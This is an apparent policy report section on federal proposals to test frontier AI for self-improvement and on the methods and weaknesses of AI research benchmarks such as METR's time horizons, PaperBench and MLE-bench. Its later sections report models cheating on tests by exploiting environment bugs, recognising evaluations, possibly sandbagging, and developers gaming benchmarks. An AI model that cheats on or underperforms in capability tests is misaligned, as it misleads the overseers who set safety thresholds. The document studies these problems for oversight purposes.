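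Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI companies, objects in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI would let CAISI set only the audit method. Fathom would rather have CAISI set safety outcomes, which define what is safe enough. Outcome standards make sense for a risk that people know how to measure. For self-improvement, an agreed method would be a sensible start, because nobody could yet tell whether a company had met an outcome standard.

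Under the blueprint, Congress would override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, including the California and New York laws that OpenAI wants to build on. Khan warns that if CAISI's methods were not ready by then, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones worked. TheZvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* treats the plan as a serious starting point but raises a similar worry that federal officials might not enforce the new rules, or might enforce them selectively, and the states could no longer step in.

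OpenAI asked for more in September, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2026), published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities, common measures of progress towards self-improvement, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In June OpenAI had said it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in present systems, by which it meant AI accelerating AI development. Lehane wrote in September that AI was speeding up parts of the research, but that this was "not recursive self-improvement". Both statements can be true, because the June definition is loose and the September one is strict. But since one company gave both answers within about three months, a law that leaves its terms undefined will get very different answers from five companies.

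### The Institute for Progress recommendations

In early August, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a report by Fist, Khan (a different Khan) and colleagues, with 23 recommendations that respond to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The first few deal with what the public and the government can find out about automated research.

The figures IFP lists as useful would settle several of the questions that Northfield's answers left open. They include how often people review or step in on each type of task, how computing power is split between experiments designed by AI and by people, and how far a company's internal models outperform its public ones. IFP would also like a breakdown of what drives each company's progress, such as better algorithms or better data. With such figures from several companies over a few years, researchers could begin to estimate how much AI speeds up the work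 as well as how much it is used.

IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily and recommends against a legal mandate. It would reserve legal duties for how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents they have had, how they treat whistleblowers, and what behaviour they train their models to follow. It thinks commercial secrecy is manageable, because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. It argues that the public interest in figures about a particular company outweighs the company's interest in keeping them secret, with exceptions for new breakthroughs.

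This seems too trusting. IFP finds that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety plans that cover internal models, but nothing specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. A company with alarming figures would have the most reason to keep them private. IFP is cautious because it believes policy should not create regulatory machinery that someone could easily misuse, but a duty to report a few numbers would create little of it.

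Others would make such disclosure compulsory. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would do so. H.R. 10180 falls between the two positions. Companies could refuse the agreement it proposes, but those that signed would have to give officials the figures, in confidence if the memorandum provided for it. IFP might not object, since it accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government.

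IFP makes a bolder proposal for CAISI, with what it calls a minimum of 184 staff and $84 million a year. That is more than eight times the office's regular budget and about what Britain spends on its institute. CAISI would also get a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which would address the isolation that gave its testing so little influence in June.

IFP would also place CAISI staff inside the companies to follow their main research projects and internal deployments. This could reveal more about self-improvement than any questionnaire. An official who sat with Northfield's engineers for a month would notice the ten-second approvals without asking for a sample. However, the companies would have to agree to the arrangement, and officials who depend on a company's goodwill for access may become reluctant to embarrass it.

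Finally, IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for a period of very fast progress, including how much human oversight automated research needs and what level of risk would be unacceptable. IFP argues that there would be no time to write them if progress accelerated sharply. It doesn't claim that conditions already justify acting on them.

### Dean Ball's doubts

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who writes Hyperdimensional, doubted in his February essay that officials could write good standards for automated research, partly because it was too early. More capable AI will change what standards can achieve, and people will understand the risks better once they have seen more of the technology. A rule written in early 2026 could protect the wrong practice.

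But Ball did not want the public to take companies at their word. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety group called the Midas Project alleged within a day that the company had broken SB 53 by not following its own safety policy. Ball took no position on the allegation, but it worried him that no trusted body existed to settle it, so people argued about it online.

Ball proposes that private bodies verify companies' safety claims under federal oversight. These verifiers would report publicly and privately, and could report to the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. His model is company auditing, in which a private body writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision. He roughly estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue.

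An insurer could agree to cover some of an AI company's legal liability only if the company passed verification, so Congress would not necessarily have to pass a law. (Ball disclosed that he advises, and owns a small stake in, a startup that works on AI insurance.) Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required audits but did not specify who would do them or who would pay. Ball thinks the legislators were probably right to remove those provisions.

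His argument is a weak objection to H.R. 10180, which would only have officials run a test and ask questions. Ball has also since been friendly to government testing. In a post that TheZvi quotes, he called OpenAI's blueprint "reasonable" because a civilian agency working mostly in the open would be unlikely to turn its tests into a licence to operate. He was more worried about the classified tests under Trump's June order. His argument would apply more strongly if officials later used a score to decide what a company may do.

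Measurement still needs some standards, such as whether a ten-second approval counts as human review. A private verifier might well decide that better than a NIST official, but would have a reason to go easy on the company if the company was paying. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal research group LawAI, makes that case against letting developers choose their verifiers. Ball acknowledges the danger that industry could capture these organisations and that verification could become a box-ticking exercise.

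Even with private verification, the government would need to build its own expertise. In his newsletter *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark (2026) describes a proposal that favors having private bodies compete to oversee AI companies. It still concludes that any such system would depend on some technical competence inside government, because officials who cannot judge a test cannot tell a careful verifier from a lenient one.

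## How a model's ability to do AI research is tested

Under H.R. 10180, NIST's agreements would have to cover a model's ability to do AI research, but officials would choose the test. Researchers have built several kinds. Most give the model a goal that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster, and the best models now do very well on many of these. In a few, the model answers an open question and experts judge the answer, and models do much worse on those. The same model could therefore look alarming or harmless, depending on which test officials picked.

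### Engineering tasks timed against people

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, built one of the best-known tests, RE-Bench. It consists of seven hard machine learning engineering problems, each meant to take eight hours. Skilled professionals attempt the same problems, so METR can compare a model with people.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues give an example of such a test, an eight-hour task from METR's wider collection. The model receives a program that tries out stock trades on past data and must make it about 30 times faster by rewriting the slow parts for a graphics chip (GPU), without changing what the program does. The model reads the code, writes a new version, times it and tries again. At the end, a scoring program checks the result.

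In RE-Bench, METR sets the pass mark for each problem at the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. This makes the result easy to explain to an official, but a model that just misses the average gets the same result as one that achieves nothing.

### The time horizon

METR combines RE-Bench with many shorter tasks to produce its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The usual rate is 50%. METR times the people who succeed at each task, runs the model about eight times on the same task, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve:

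*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time people need for the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms in base 2, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of success) fall by β each time the task doubles in length.

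Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original set of tasks, according to METR (2026). A 289-minute task is 3.42 doublings longer than a 27-minute one. Between those lengths, the odds of success fall from four to one to even, a drop of 1.39 in the log-odds. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41 per doubling of task length.

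An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. Multiplying 0.73 by 0.41 gives a drop of 0.30 in the log-odds, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.30), or about 43%. This is an average over many tasks, so the model might complete some eight-hour tasks nearly every time and others never.

The slope matters because two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter. A company that wanted to leave such a model unsupervised would have to give it jobs much shorter than its 50% horizon.

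The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. When METR timed fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times more closely. Someone who already knows the code might therefore finish a contractor's eight-hour task in about 30 to 90 minutes, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what an experienced engineer at an AI company does in a day.

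### The latest horizons

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested many of the models. The table also includes two later results, one that Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and one from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
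| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Near the limit of METR's tasks |

These numbers are less exact than they look. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a correction to a modelling error, and the ranges for the newest models are very wide. But even the lowest plausible figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 40 times the highest for GPT-4.

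The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting date. According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic later estimated the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. The new set lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones.

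If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, a model would reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newer date is a rough extrapolation because METR had very few tasks longer than a day to base it on.

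*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible formula for the curve and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, the straight line on METR's chart makes early progress look harder than it was. The finding is also a reason for caution about the 27 minutes in the worked example, because in that range a small change in a model's success rate could move its 80% horizon a long way.

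In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few require the model to manage a scarce resource or penalize it for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong for AI research, much of which is software engineering. But a long time horizon is much better evidence that a model can carry out a plan than that it can come up with one.

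### Competitions and replications

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can build and train other models. It uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. In one contest, competitors predict how quickly the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines breaks down.

The model under test gets the contest's instructions and data, a computer with one GPU, and 24 hours. It has to prepare the data, choose a type of predictive model, train it, and submit a file of predictions for unseen cases. It can check that the file is valid, but not how accurate the predictions are. A program then scores the file and calculates where it would have placed among the original human entrants. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, finishing in the top 10% earns a bronze medal and finishing in the top 5% earns a silver.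 The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

The predictions must come from a model trained for the contest, so the model under test can't submit answers it remembers. It also may not look up other people's solutions. A more basic limit is that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a way to keep score, which AI researchers often have to work out themselves, as Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

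*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The researchers chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and wrote a detailed marking scheme for each with one of its authors. One of the papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when it learns something new. The model reads the paper and has to write all the code for the paper's experiments without seeing the original code, along with a script that runs everything. The testers copy its work to a clean computer and run the script, so the model gets no credit for typing in the published numbers.

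Another AI model then grades the work against the marking scheme, which has 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. For the paper on forgetting, the criteria include whether the code makes predictions with a particular model on a particular dataset, whether a certain comparison has run, and whether accuracy falls, as the paper reports, when part of the method is removed. Each criterion has a weight. If these three were the only criteria and had weights of 1, 1 and 2, a model that wrote and ran the code correctly but got a different result would score 50%.

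A low score can still be good, because the test is hard for people too. Starace and colleagues asked eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning to try to replicate some of the same papers. On three papers, the best human attempts scored an average of 41% after 48 hours of work.

An easier kind of replication test no longer distinguishes the best models. In CORE-Bench, a model gets a paper's original code and data and has to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. A new replication test would need to have the model write the code itself, as PaperBench does.

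### Speeding up training code

Anthropic tests every model it releases on how much faster it can make code that trains a small AI system. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, and the final version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude's speed-up on this test rose from threefold to 52-fold.

Claude Opus 4 achieved the lower figure in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview the higher one in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

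Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing Claude's result with those of earlier models and a person is more useful, since they all start from the same code. By that comparison, Claude went from somewhat worse than a good researcher given a working day to far better in under a year.

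METR got a very different result when it started from code that people had already tuned. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a record-setting version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 a run to improve it. Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains from two older models turned out to be random variation.

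METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. METR calls this figure very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort involved. METR compares models with people by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model achieves more for the same money. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

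A company's training code is heavily tuned, so it is much more like the speedrun than like Anthropic's test. For a government worried about faster AI progress, the 1.5% is therefore more informative than the 52-fold figure, though it may still be too low for a company that spends more. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists another speedrun experiment, in which agents ran a large automated search over training settings and reportedly beat the human baseline.

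### Open-ended research

In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, several Claude agents worked on a larger problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

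The agents proposed and designed every experiment, which is more than most tests require. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, so the agents always had a score to improve. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an AI agent works on a research question with no numerical score to aim for. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data meets data unlike what it learned from. They gave the agent each paper's central question and asked the paper's original authors, who had already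 spent months on that question, to grade the agent's answer.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and internet access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It read the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The researchers fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but the agent did all the research engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected it to get stuck in errors.

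The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agent's early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but it gave up on them too quickly, after small and weak experiments. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. A second AI agent reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, and the first agent responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

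Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a further run on one of the questions. These results are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not produce strong research on these questions. They are little help in estimating how often those models would fail on other questions, or how well the stronger models released since would do.

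Anonymous peer review would remove the graders' bias, and a few AI-written papers have passed it. Of three papers by one system submitted to a conference workshop, one scored high enough to be accepted. But peer review is noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer could also submit dozens of papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

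### Tests of research judgement

Some newer tests measure judgement without requiring the model to produce a whole paper. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

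Those were moments when the person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models are better at finding an alternative to a bad plan, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update found that models' abilities on tasks a computer can check were still growing exponentially.

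How much weak judgement matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that big new ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model with poor judgement could still speed up research a great deal if a few people chose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Until someone finds out, a government would be unwise to rely only on tests that a computer can score, or to be reassured by a rejected conference paper.

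### What a federal test set could contain

No single test covers the whole research process.

| Test | Ideas | Code | Experiments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Ways to reach a set goal | Yes | Yes | Little, because a score usually shows what works |
| MLE-bench | Choice of predictive model | Yes | Yes | Some, in choosing what to submit |
| PaperBench | None, because the paper supplies them | Yes, from scratch | Yes | Some, in planning the work |
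| Speeding up training code | Ways to save time | Yes | Yes, mostly short ones | Little |
| Shadow evaluation | Yes, within a set question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these tests covers choosing which question to study or working at the scale of a frontier training run, which would cost far too much to repeat for a test. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, as Anthropic's supervision project showed.

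A sensible set of federal tests would combine four of the five. MLE-bench is the easiest to drop because the skills it tests overlap with those in the engineering tasks, and its contests and many of their solutions are public. One run through all 75 contests also takes 1,800 hours of GPU time. The government would need its own private engineering tasks and recent papers, since a model may have learned from the public ones.

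The estimate below uses prices from existing tests where possible. Each 12-hour PaperBench attempt cost about $400 to run and $66 to grade, and the estimate assumes the same $400 for an engineering task. An attempt at the training code is priced at METR's limit of $10,000. An open research question is priced at $5,000, which includes the $3,000 Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model use and an assumed $2,000 for GPUs.

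| Part of the test set | Computing per model | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 eight-hour engineering tasks, eight attempts each | $64,000 | 480 hours once, for three people to try each task |
| 20 papers to replicate, three attempts each | $28,000 | 800 hours once, for five days' work on each marking scheme |
| Five runs at speeding up well-tuned training code | $50,000 | 40 hours per model, to check that gains are real |
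| Ten unpublished research questions | $50,000 | 240 hours per model, for three days' grading of each answer |
| Total | $192,000 | 1,280 hours once and 280 hours per model |

At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, the expert time would cost $192,000 once and $42,000 for each model. Testing ten models in a year would cost about $2.5 million, a quarter of the $10 million that CAISI gets from Congress. That total excludes the salaries of the staff who would build and run the tests. The $150 rate is also probably low for experienced AI researchers, and newer models may make good use of much larger budgets.

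CAISI could save money by running the engineering and training-code tests on every model and the open research questions only on the strongest ones. Six days of work and a few days of grading would fit within the 30 days of early access that the June executive order allows for cyber testing. Each round would need unpublished work from ten groups of researchers, because a question loses much of its value once the paper is public. Finding groups willing to share that work would be harder than fitting the tests into the time allowed.

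The cost of expert time will also rise as models improve and the tasks used to test them get longer. It takes 480 hours of work for three people to each try 20 eight-hour tasks. If each task took a month, the three could try only one in the same 480 hours. METR already has this problem with its longer tasks. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them.

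## Why test scores can understate or overstate that ability

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours from the same attempts, depending only on how it counted those in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Other errors are harder to see, and they can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. A government that attaches legal duties to a score needs to know whether the score is likely to be too low or too high.

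### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them excluded and with them counted as successes.

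Suppose a law restricted any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours, or one working week.

| How testers treat cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of AI progress.

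A model's score can depend on how testers count cheating. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds twice and fails once without cheating, and it cheats on the other three attempts. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if testers leave those attempts out and 83% if cheating counts as success.

Leaving out the attempts in which a model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as it did on the others. If models tend to cheat when they are stuck, this overstates their ability. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which helps to explain an interval whose upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

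Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a test of research ability, because exploiting a bug doesn't show that a model could have done the research. But it gives a low estimate, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the bug had not been there.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion is reasonable, but METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on its own measurement.

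The scoring rule would also affect some companies much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the chance of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. METR thinks that the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, and Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps. Two testers could therefore get different horizons from the same tasks if one wrote stricter instructions.

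### The ceiling of METR's tasks

The 270-hour figure is also far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so nobody could tell whether the model was above or below a 40-hour threshold.

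Running the same five tasks more often would not help much, because the success rate depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With five tasks, replacing one that a model always solves with one that it never solves lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points.

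Statistical choices also affect scores more near the ceiling. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. When METR switched to new tasks and testing software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Fithian found that assuming success falls with task length at the same rate for every model gives better predictions of METR's data. METR's original method fits a separate rate to each model, so some apparent differences in reliability between models may be noise.

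A ceiling usually makes the best models look weaker than they are, because a model that can only just solve every task gets the same score as one that could solve much harder tasks. It can also leave officials with no result. METR publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and in early September 2026 it had no such estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

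METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America. The test can now measure greater ability, but models may soon exceed the new limit. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If a model did as well on a test of AI research, officials would know that its ability exceeded what the test could measure, but not by how much.

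### Weak elicitation and small budgets

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. A model needs software around it, called a scaffold, to run commands, open files and keep track of its work. METR chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small practice set of tasks and fixing failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

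If testers don't know how to get the most out of a model, its score will be too low. A developer that has used the model internally for months will probably know how to do this better than testers who have had it for two weeks. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. But if a high score led to restrictions, a developer would have a reason to help less, and testers might never know what they had missed. The British institute says that its hacking results show only the minimum a model can do. The same caution applies to tests of AI research.

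A small computing budget also lowers the score. METR limits how long each attempt can run and how much text the model can process, and checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. Companies can afford much higher limits. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The federal test set priced above allows $400 for each attempt at an eight-hour engineering task. A researcher's daily bill covers many tasks, so the comparison is loose, but a $400 limit could understate what the model would do for a company willing to spend much more.

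A larger budget does not always raise a model's score. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment spent less than half of their budget. Testers should therefore try several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, they have not found the model's limit.

### Familiar tasks and tidy scoring

A score is too high if the model saw the tasks, or very similar ones, during training. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on the same kinds of problem. This would work especially well where METR has few tasks. According to the post, METR had only six tasks of two to four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and the model solved none. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching the model to hack. If so, one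 missing skill lowered its score for general engineering, and a few months of training on hacking contests could have raised the score just as misleadingly. The post does not show that any developer has trained a model this way to raise its score.

Tidy, computer-scored tasks also overstate how well models would do at real research. METR has found that models do worse on messier work, and much worse when the scoring covers the quality of the whole result. Training widens this gap by giving models the most practice at the kind of task that testers prefer. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from rewarding models for correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them.

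OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap is. In October, its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success falls with task length at the rate calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with even the lowest of GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons should solve about 69% of METR's three-hour tasks and 59% of its six-hour tasks.

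The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap much higher. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at work with the length that benchmarks predict. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI's models and 41 times too long for Google's, for which the actual length is about nine minutes.

Some of this gap arises because the two sides count hours differently. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than staff who knew the code, and adjusting for this would reduce Naam's gaps to between twofold and eightfold. His benchmark figures are also projections from a general index of AI capability, because METR has not measured the newest models. But even a twofold error could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

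### Few human comparison times

Every time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR has few measurements of that. Fithian reports that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no usable human time.

The human times can be wrong in either direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in four and nine hours and a third gives up after 16. The geometric mean, which METR uses, is six hours for the two who finished. Including the third person, who would have needed more than 16 hours, raises it to at least 8.3. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code makes tasks look longer than they are.

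In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the size of these errors. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours.

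The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. (ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the trend.) METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly what any one model can do, which is what a legal threshold would depend on.

### Models that recognise a test

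Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages from OpenAI's safety document reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement, so evaluation awareness is growing in the models whose research ability matters most.

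A capability test understates a model's ability if the model deliberately does worse than it can, which is often called sandbagging. A model might do this if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. The error would be largest for a model that was both very capable and good at hiding it.

It is unclear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Another study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, because the model seemed to know it was being tested. Capability tests are somewhat less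 vulnerable to this problem, because a model that can fake good behaviour still can't write code beyond its ability.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, but the model cheated mostly to score higher, which is some evidence against sandbagging. METR found the misbehaviour slightly reassuring because it was easy to see and OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it.

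Testers can at least measure the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable a particular test is. Officials could use it to choose tests that look more like ordinary work. When testing AI research skills, a developer could also mix test tasks with the real tasks it gives its models every day, which would make the test tasks much harder to pick out.

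### What a testing regime could require

The first requirement should be held-out tasks, which the developer has never seen. A developer could still train on similar problems, and a held-out task can still be too tidy or too short. These tasks are also hard to keep private. When METR tests an open model, it uses only hosting companies that will not keep its data. A developer that runs its own model for the testers would have to make the same promise, and officials would need a way to check that the developer kept it.

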